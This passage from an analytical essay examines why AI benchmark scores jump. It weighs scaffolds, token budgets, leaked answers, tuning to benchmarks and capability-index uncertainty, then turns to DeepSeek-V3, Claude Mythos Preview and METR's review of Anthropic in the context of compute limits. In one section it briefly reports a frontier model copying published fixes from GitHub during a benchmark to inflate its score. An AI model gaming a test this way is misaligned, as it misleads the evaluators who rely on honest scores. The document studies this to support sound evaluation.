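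The largest gaps seem to come from a scaffold that suits a particular model badly. With CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 scored only 51.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. Scores differ much less between competent scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's simple general scaffolds with the elaborate coding products Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models, and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. On SWE-Serve, a minimal scaffold produced the higher score in the table and Anthropic's Claude Code the lower one. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that scaffolds changed the number of tokens per solved task by up to 40 times, but the success rate by at most 8 percentage points.

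A better scaffold could therefore believably explain a large jump if the old one lost information or didn't suit the old model, but this is less believable if the developer replaced one good coding scaffold with another.

The improvement may come from someone other than the model's developer. ARC Prize (2025) verified the results of a scaffold by the company Poetiq that uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to propose a solution to a puzzle, check it and revise it repeatedly. The scaffold scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, while the model alone scored 31%. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per task, so much of the gain probably came from the extra inference compute. Google trained nothing new, so an inspector searching its data centres would not have found the cause.

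### Capabilities that appear after training

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the best score it could reach. To close it, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) follow a checklist that covers prompts, tools and fixes for obvious failures. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have often drawn hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A new high score can therefore come from a model that was trained much earlier.

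The public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, includes three entries from different dates that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold called epam-ai-run. They solved 40%, 55% and 63% of the tasks (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Have Converged*). Part of this rise may come from the model, because Anthropic released more than one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the leaderboard's records don't always distinguish them. But a separate study that Starace cites found a similar gap for this model on the same benchmark, with scores of 33% under low elicitation effort and 62% under high effort.

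This affects the observer's fourth premise, which compares the size of a jump with the time in which software could have improved. If a capability appears in January in a model whose training ended the previous spring, part of the jump dates from that spring. A score published after a compute limit took effect might even come from a model trained before the limit.

Researchers disagree about whether elicitation gaps are still large. In the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one reader argues that the gap has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning already draws out most of what a model can do on tasks like those it trained on. He says it may be larger, though, for messy tasks that are hard to check. Results on SWE-bench Verified fit this view. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists higher scores for the developers'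 own scaffolds than for a minimal one, by 11 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 with Gemini 3 Pro, although the test settings didn't always match.

Starace, by contrast, found that the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold at GAIA's harder level, although he had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. But he ran the models without extended reasoning, which probably left more for the scaffold to do, and the scaffold that did worst also had different tools. Together with the ARC-AGI-3 results, his findings suggest that a long-delayed jump is now unlikely on standard programming tasks but still possible on work that developers haven't trained models for.

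### A larger token budget

Testers usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens to keep costs down. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when AISI raised this limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A later AISI study shows how much changing the token cap can distort a trend. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, one frontier model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. At the lower cap, the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 67 to 91 days. An observer who overlooked the new cap would therefore mistake the sixfold rise, about 2.6 doublings, for six to eight months of progress. At the higher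 cap, the time horizon doubled faster, every 40 to 50 days, because newer models make better use of a large token budget.

More tokens don't raise scores on every test. On a benchmark of medical questions, the models in the AISI study stopped improving within the standard budget. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens on its software tasks, the preliminary result barely changed. If a developer attributes a jump to a larger budget, comparing the same model's scores on the same tests at several budgets can confirm or refute that explanation.

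### Leaked answers, tuned agents and repaired tests

SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from public software projects, so the correct fixes are on the internet. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that solved 351 of the 731 tasks by copying the published fix word for word from GitHub during the test. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up 16% of the benchmark. A developer that gave network access to its new model but not its old one could report a jump of that size even if the new model were no better.

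Blocking network access doesn't help if the answers were already in the training data, and this leakage is harder to measure. ARC Prize found a sign of it while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles that represent colours as numbers. The prompt didn't say which number stood for which colour, yet the model used the benchmark's own code in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)". ARC Prize concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the training data, but couldn't tell whether Google had intended this or how much it raised the score.

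High scores on public tasks can have causes other than leakage. If leakage explained the results on SWE-bench Verified, the leading agents should do better on older tasks, which have been online longer. Liu and colleagues found no detectable effect of task age.

Developers can also tune an agent to a test without ever seeing the answers. Nadgir and colleagues describe how a team runs its agent on a benchmark, looks at the failures, and adjusts the prompts, tools and time limits until the failures disappear. Some of these adjustments also help with other tasks, while others only suit the quirks of that benchmark. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an extreme case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game environment with a hand-built scaffold, but 0% in an unfamiliar environment.

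To check for tuning, Nadgir and colleagues wrote 19 new tasks of the same type, mostly from fields the original benchmark didn't cover. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% on the original tasks and 89.5% on the new ones. At the highest effort, it scored 97.4% on the original tasks and 100% on the new ones. These differences mean little with so few tasks, which suggests the high scores on the original benchmark were mostly genuine.

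Scores can also rise because someone corrected the test. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In one repaired task, the agent had to list the applications on a computer. The hidden check required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to answer "Sample.app", and every system failed. After the researchers added the missing detail to the instructions, all five systems they tested passed. An observer who compared an old model's score on the original tasks with a new model's score on the corrected ones would mistake the effect of such repairs for an improvement in the model.

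### Release dates and catching up

A developer that improves steadily will still seem to improve suddenly if it skips releases. If its best internal model gains one point a month, outsiders will see 2-point steps when it releases every two months, but the 10-point jump of the running example when it waits ten months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by preparing its data in several ways. One version draws a straight line between successive record-setting models and takes a value for every day, so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress. This works for the whole industry, where some company sets a record every few months. For a single developer that has released nothing for a year, the line shows only the average pace, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement was gradual.

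A developer that starts behind can rise unusually fast without passing anyone. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. Suppose a developer is 8 points behind and draws level four months later. The leaders gain about 8 points in that time, so the developer gains about 16. The right comparison for this gain is the faster catch-up rates discussed under training algorithms, rather than the developer's own earlier trend, which would make it look suspicious.

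### Smooth improvement that looks sudden

Some jumps appear because a benchmark gives credit only for finished tasks. If a task takes n steps, an error at any step ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability p, then the chance of success is

p^n

If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole task from 12% to 36%. Raising it to 98% brings the task's success rate to 67%.

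| Steps in the task | Success at 90% per step | Success at 95% per step | Success at 98% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 13% |

The three columns could describe successive versions of one model. On a single-step test, the model would start out good and improve slightly. On the 20-step test, its success rate would rise more than fivefold, and on the 100-step test it would seem to gain a new ability suddenly.

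The formula underestimates the success rate of most real agents, because they can notice a mistake and go back. A scaffold can therefore produce a large jump by making the model check its work. If checking catches half of all errors, a model with 90% reliability per step behaves like one with 95%, and its success rate on 20-step tasks roughly triples. Starace found that agents with structured scaffolds did recover more often from errors partway through the harder tasks.

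The same arithmetic is behind a debate about "emergent abilities". In 2022, a team led by Jason Wei at Google used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example was multi-digit arithmetic, where scores stayed near zero over a wide range of training compute and then rose steeply. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that the suddenness usually came from the scoring. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit counts as a failure, just as a task with one wrong step does. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with scale.

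Defenders of emergence reply that for many purposes only the finished result matters, since a nearly correct sum or program may be useless, so a sharp rise in complete successes is a real change in what people can do with the model. They also point to later work from Tsinghua University, which found some tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pre-training loss fell below a threshold, even with a smoother measure of performance.

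In a dispute over a compute limit, both sides of this debate give a reason not to infer a large training run from a jump on one benchmark. If the scoring makes progress look sudden, a small improvement in the model is enough to explain the jump. If some abilities do appear at a threshold, a developer may have crossed it with slightly more compute or slightly better software. Scoring each step separately, or giving partial credit for incomplete tasks, would show whether the model had been improving steadily before the jump.

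### Why capability indices are uncertain at the top

A capability index avoids relying on one test, but its estimate for the newest and strongest model is also its least certain. The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, introduced earlier, has the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Nobody knows any of these numbers beforehand. A computer program looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores.

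For example, three models can be compared using two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1 per point on the invented scale. On the older benchmark, model A scores 50%, so its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 73%, so its ability is 10 points higher. On a new, harder benchmark, B scores 27%, which puts its ability 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, and model C scores 50%. C is therefore 10 points above B and 20 points above A, although A and C were not tested on the same benchmark.

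The result depends on the slope of the new benchmark, which is hard to estimate when only a few models have been tested on it. If the slope is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same scores put C only 5 points above B. If B is the declared model from the running example, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and C is the suspicious new one, C's implied training compute falls from 6 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.9 × 10^25. The index also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, and a different shape would change the distances between models.

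Nearly perfect scores cause a more serious problem. On a test of 100 questions with a slope of 0.1, going from 50 to 51 right answers raises the ability estimate by 0.4 points. Going from 98 to 99 raises it by 7 points, which corresponds to five times as much training compute. A single lucky guess could produce that increase. A few questions with wrong answer keys can distort the estimate in a similar way, because they keep even a perfect model below 100%.

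Leading models are now in this range on many tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, with a 95% interval from 98.4% to 99.8%. At a slope of 0.1, that interval covers 21 points, or a factor of more than 100 in implied training compute. Liu and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the individual tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found that the uncertainty about ability was about 50% larger for a top-ten agent than for a typical one. The ten best agents all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 could distinguish between them.

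Harder tests would solve this, but they are expensive to make and soon become too easy. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a member of METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6's true time horizon was beyond what METR's tasks could measure accurately. AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap makes it possible to compare models by lowering their scores.

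The choice of tests in the index also affects whether a jump appears. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress and found it in three, including the ECI. These three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on machine-learning puzzles that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Checking the separate benchmarks behind an index can therefore help explain a jump. A rise on nearly all of them is harder to attribute to tuning, leaked answers or one better scaffold than a rise on two programming tests. However, either a larger training run or an improvement in general training methods could produce such a broad rise.

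## Three real jumps and what investigators found

Investigators can't identify the cause of a broad rise in scores from the scores alone. Outsiders tried to find the cause using other evidence for DeepSeek's V3 model in early 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company. None of these cases involved a treaty limit on compute, but they show how well investigators can identify the cause of a jump and how much that depends on what they are allowed to see.

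### DeepSeek-V3 and the suspicion of hidden chips

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a model whose parameters anyone can download. It performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks, yet the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts its training cost at only $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get this figure. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

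Some people doubted that DeepSeek had managed with so little. In a January 2025 television interview, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't discuss them because of American export controls, but he offered no documents. US officials also suspected the company of holding unauthorised H100s, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

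These suspicions conflated two claims, that DeepSeek owned more chips than it admitted and that V3 took more compute than DeepSeek reported. The first could be true and the second false, since a company with 50,000 H100s can still train a model on 2,048 H800s and use its other chips for other work. Export controls restrict which chips a company can have. A compute limit restricts how the company uses them, but a hidden stock would still matter because it could be used to break the limit. At a third of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s could reach the imaginary ceiling of 10^25 FLOP in about a week.

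V3's performance was another reason to doubt DeepSeek's figures. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much training compute as those figures imply for V3, but did significantly worse on benchmarks. Someone who estimated V3's compute by comparing it with Llama would have concluded that DeepSeek was understating it by more than half. Epoch AI attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, because Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's architectural innovations.

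DeepSeek published enough for outsiders to check whether its figures fit together. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million of the reported chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Epoch AI uses a peak 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for the H800. At that speed, the chips could have done at most 9.5 × 10^24 operations in the reported hours, so they must have achieved 35% of their peak. But DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic with less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster. Epoch AI gets about 23% when it uses the 8-bit speed of a slower version of the H800, 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Both results are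 within the 15% to 35% that it normally assumes for pre-training.

The same arithmetic shows how large a run could fit into those hours. At 35% of that peak 8-bit speed, the top of Epoch AI's range, the chips would have performed 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the imaginary ceiling of 10^25. Reaching the ceiling would have taken about 70% of peak speed.

However, this only tests whether the figures are consistent with each other. Anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded model, but the token and chip-hour counts come from DeepSeek alone, and a finished model doesn't record how much text it was trained on. If DeepSeek had really trained V3 on 60 trillion tokens, which would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and then divided both the tokens and the chip-hours by four in its report, the implied chip utilisation would have been the same. The check would catch a developer only if it falsified one number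 without changing the other in proportion.

There are good reasons to believe the reported figures anyway. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* lists several techniques that made the run cheap. The mixture-of-experts design and training the model to predict several tokens at once produce a better model from the same number of operations, which helps explain why V3 beat models trained with more compute. Partial 8-bit arithmetic and custom software for communication between chips reduce the hours those operations take, which helps explain why DeepSeek needed so few chip-hours. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued in his January 2025 essay that V3's cost was no lower than the existing industry trend would predict.

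### What the $6 million left out

Much of the controversy came from comparing the cost of one training run with other companies' total spending. DeepSeek's report states that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. SemiAnalysis compares the figure to a single item on a bill of materials. One of V3's innovations, which reduces the memory the model needs to handle long texts, took a team several months and many chip-hours to develop. According to The Decoder, developing V3 cost an estimated tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. DeepSeek could therefore have spent $500 million on hardware and still have reported the cost of the training run honestly.

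The reported hours also leave out the training of any teacher model. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distilling it from a model in its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours it lists for post-training don't include training that teacher. This omission is probably small. DeepSeek later said that training R1 from V3's base model cost $294,000, which at $2 an hour is 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of V3's total. If V3's teacher took a similar amount, including it would hardly change the 3.3 × 10^24 figure. The reported hours also wouldn't include the training of a teacher that belonged to another company, or a large earlier run that DeepSeek abandoned and didn't report.

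Later disclosures settled some of the questions about hardware. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that it trained R1 on 512 H800s, and Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek received these chips before the US restrictions on them took effect. DeepSeek also acknowledged using A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in preparatory work on a smaller prototype. These disclosures are consistent with the reported size of the V3 run and don't confirm the suspicion about H100s. I think the 3.3 × 10^24 figure is probably right, although a treaty inspector would want to see the records behind the token count.

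### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but didn't release it to the public. In the system card, a document that reports a model's test results and risks, Anthropic scored the model on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version, called AECI, includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable to Epoch AI's. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models had followed a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above it.

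Anthropic measured the change by fitting one line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and a steeper line to those after it. The result depended heavily on where it put the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points per year) | Later slope (points per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both rows describe the same jump. With the later breakpoint, the steep line covers only two months and depends almost entirely on one new model, so any single step looks like a very fast trend. The earlier breakpoint spreads the step over a longer period. Nobody could tell from these scores whether Anthropic had started improving its models faster or had made one unusually large improvement. Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the change would continue.

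Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The people involved told it in interviews that they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic considered this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because it regarded the advances as sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

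Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, so its statement contrasted human research with AI assistance. It didn't say how much training compute the model had used, which is what someone enforcing a compute limit would need to know. The statement is consistent with human researchers having found a better training method, worked out how to make a much larger run succeed, or done both.

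Several outsiders suspected a larger run. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted a substantial increase in training compute during 2026, probably mostly in pre-training. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that Mythos Preview had taken around 10^27 FLOP. Leaked material also suggested that the model was in a new tier, larger than the Opus models.

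These clues make a larger model likely, but they don't show that size caused the whole jump. An estimate based on a company's chips shows only what it could have trained, and Anthropic also needed chips for experiments and customers. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have roughly matched the industry's long-term trend for that date, so Mythos Preview could have been much larger than Anthropic's previous models without being unusually large for its time.

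Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, fell back onto the old trend. A method that immediately improved all of Anthropic's models should have improved Opus 4.7 too, so its ordinary score fits better with an advantage specific to Mythos Preview, such as its size. But the announcement dates are weak evidence of when Anthropic settled each model's design, and the new methods may have come too late for Opus 4.7. Seven months later, METR was able to use scores from models that outsiders had never seen.

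### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff spent the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to METR's own description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they also had access to measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute in each, and forecasts for a future model.

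This access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor was given the chance. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

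METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team settled on a speed-up of about two, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

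When METR included models from all developers, the ratio for Anthropic fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier models were more capable than they scored, so the company seemed to start from further back. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic also improved relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which would make its later pace look faster.

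Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one can still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step with no lasting change in pace. The newer, unreleased models make this much harder to believe, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most of the company's employees gained access. Using that date also avoids some of the false jumps that appear when a developer delays or skips a public release.

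METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. This is compatible with Greenblatt's guess, since Anthropic's training runs could have kept growing at their earlier pace and reached 10^27 FLOP on schedule. The finding also wouldn't be enough to show that a developer had complied with a compute limit. If a developer's largest run uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP and its runs keep growing at a steady 5x a year, they pass 10^25 FLOP in less than four months. An inspector would need the totals for each run. METR saw data on training compute that might have been detailed enough for this, but it was investigating the pace of growth.

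METR had less to go on in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of its August report, which METR could read, Anthropic was less definite. It put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's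 early warning threshold.

The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, the evidence an observer would most want when a developer attributes a jump to better software. METR could disclose when a conclusion depended on something it couldn't publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

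### AI-assisted research as an innocent explanation

AI can speed up software progress by doing part of the research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI assistance they now try far more of them. If a company tests more ideas each month, it finds compute multipliers sooner, and its next model is better for the same training compute. This doesn't breach any limit on training runs. But it weakens the suspicious observer's fourth premise, because rates of software progress measured before AI did much of the work may understate the current rate.

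METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. It called the figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

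Measures of how much faster individual researchers work point in the same direction, but they are weak evidence about the company's progress, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait just as long for chips to run the experiment. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output if each line of code is worth as much as before, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

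Cotra works out how much research would have to speed up for overall progress to double its pace. First, if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must become more than twice as fast. At the rates used earlier, training compute grows 5x a year and software becomes 10x as efficient, so effective compute grows 50x, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. Doubling that pace means 3.4 orders of magnitude a year. Training compute still supplies 0.7 of these, so software has to supply 2.7 instead of 1. Cotra similarly estimates that software would have to improve at about 2.5 to 3 times its old rate.

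The second step accounts for software progress needing both researchers' labour and compute to test ideas. If the two matter equally and research compute doesn't speed up, labour must increase by the square of the desired gain, so a 2.7x speed-up in software takes about 7.3 times as much effective labour. Cotra gives a range of 4x to 9x, then raises the estimate to around 10x because good ideas become harder to find. This is close to the 12x in the staff polls, but both numbers are too rough for the match to mean much.

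In April, Anthropic had been more sceptical of such large effects. Its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Greenblatt calculated that the fourfold gain alone would speed up progress by about 1.75x. Both estimates start from the same survey, so the difference comes from their assumptions about how much it helps to speed up researchers when experiments still need compute.

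### The objection from research compute

The growth of research compute is also at the centre of the main objection to METR's 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI let Anthropic's researchers test more ideas, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for the tests. He uses a model from Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

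If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also multiplies research compute by K, software progress becomes K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Dividing METR's 80% in that ratio gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because training runs and experiments are separate uses of chips. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli notes that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but not experiment compute. METR said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the coming year, but this would also be true if Anthropic could buy or reassign more chips. One researcher METR interviewed said that ideas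 and compute, no longer code, were holding the work back.

The weakness of the objection is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives and assumes that each additional chip costs about as much as the last. If costs rise steeply because Anthropic must take chips from training or paying customers, it would add less research compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. By the formula, AI's share of the combined effect reaches 80% if Anthropic increased research compute by less than a third of the ideal amount on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli finds this implausible after a year because leading companies pay close attention to how they divide their compute. Records of Anthropic's research compute could settle the matter.

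Part of the disagreement may only be about how to assign credit. Without AI assistance, extra research compute would have been less useful and Anthropic might not have bought it, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the effects of both the assistance and the compute. For a compute limit, it is more useful to ask how much AI would have sped up software progress if research compute had been fixed. If AI makes labour 2.7 times as productive and research compute also rises by a factor of 2.7, software improves 2.7 times as fast. With the same gain in labour productivity but constant research compute, it improves about 1.7 times as fast (2.7^0.55).

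At 10x a year, the sixfold software gain in the running example takes about nine months. With AI assistance, it takes five and a half months if research compute is fixed, and three and a half if research compute grows in proportion. In the second case, a sixfold gain in three months, which looked very odd at the old pace, is only slightly faster than expected. But the growth in research compute could breach a cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose.

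These times assume that Anthropic's acceleration would carry over to another developer, and that a ceiling on training runs wouldn't slow software progress. Neither assumption is certain. The explanation also requires a capable assistant, so a developer whose best declared model is far behind Anthropic's can't claim the same benefit unless it had access to someone else's model. If it says it used a stronger internal model, an inspector should ask how much compute that model took to train, since it could itself be the product of a secret large run.

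### Access and confidence

| Investigation | Evidence available | Firmest conclusion | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders on DeepSeek-V3 | Downloadable model, reported tokens and chip-hours | The figures are consistent with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Whether the tokens and hours are true, and what other runs took place |
| Outsiders on Mythos Preview | Published scores, a partial explanation, guesses about chip supply | The model was above Anthropic's earlier trend | The size of the run and its share of the jump |
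| METR on Anthropic | Interviews, internal scores and training-compute data | Faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration | The size of the acceleration and AI's share of it |

The outsiders who checked V3 had no access to DeepSeek, but they reached a more exact figure than METR did in eleven weeks because their question was easier. Anyone can answer it by multiplication once a developer publishes the parameter and token counts. METR wanted to know why progress had sped up, which depends on what would have happened without AI, and no company has records of that. Better access let METR rule out a cause that outsiders could only guess about, but its estimate of AI's share of the speedup was still a judgement.

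Outsiders had neither Anthropic's numbers for Mythos Preview nor access to its records, so only the reviewers who received the private details could assess the company's account. A developer accused of breaking a compute limit would face a similar difficulty. If it really had found a large compute multiplier, the best evidence of its innocence would be a full description of the method, which is also what its competitors would most want. An honest developer might therefore refuse to publish the method, so a refusal is only weak evidence of a secret run.

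Confidential access avoids some of this difficulty, but METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent. Partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates compute and letting outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor the figures. That could provide the data needed to test Tadepalli's objection. It would be less reliable against a developer hiding a training run, because the developer could omit the run from the records it shared.

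## What tests on the model can show

An observer who can't see a developer's records can still test its model, and how much the tests reveal depends on the observer's access to the model. Anyone who uses the model can ask questions, read the answers and time them. In a controlled test, the developer also lets the tester run the old and new models side by side and choose the scaffold, the token budget and the thinking mode. A tester who has the weights (the trained parameters) can measure the model itself as well as its answers.

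Ordinary users see little of how a closed model reaches its answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows users a summary of a model's reasoning and the number of tokens it took, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models leave the reasoning out by default. A user can check whether a new OpenAI model uses more reasoning tokens than the old one, but can't check whether it is repeating a leaked answer.

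### A retest that removes causes one at a time

A published rise in score can reflect both training and the way the model was tested. A tester can remove the testing effects one by one and see how much of the rise is left. The table does this for the running example, with invented figures for the points that remain. Its last column converts those points into training compute using the old curve.

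| Change to the test | Explanation it removes | Rise that remains | Implied training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (published scores) | – | 10 points | 6 × 10^25 |
| Same scaffold and tools for both models | A better scaffold | 8 points | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Same token budget and number of attempts | Longer thinking | 6 points | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Fresh, unpublished questions | Leaked answers, tuning to the test, repaired questions | 4 points | 1.5 × 10^25 |
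| Thinking switched off | Any remaining effect of thinking, and much of the effect of reinforcement learning | 1 point | 7.6 × 10^24 |

When the model is tested on fresh questions, the rise in its scores still implies more training compute than the hypothetical limit of 10^25 FLOP. But software 1.5 times as efficient would explain that rise, whereas explaining the published scores would require software 6 times as efficient.

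Using one scaffold isn't quite enough, because it may suit one of the models badly. It is safer to run both models in both scaffolds and check that the gap between them is similar in each. Both models also need testing at more than one token budget, since the older model may stop benefiting from extra tokens before the newer one does.

Switching thinking off removes the effect of longer thinking during the test, but it also removes much of what the model gained from reinforcement learning, which teaches it to reason productively. If the gap nearly disappears with thinking off, the jump probably came from reinforcement learning or longer thinking, not from pre-training. The developer could still be in breach, because reinforcement learning can itself use enough compute to exceed the limit.

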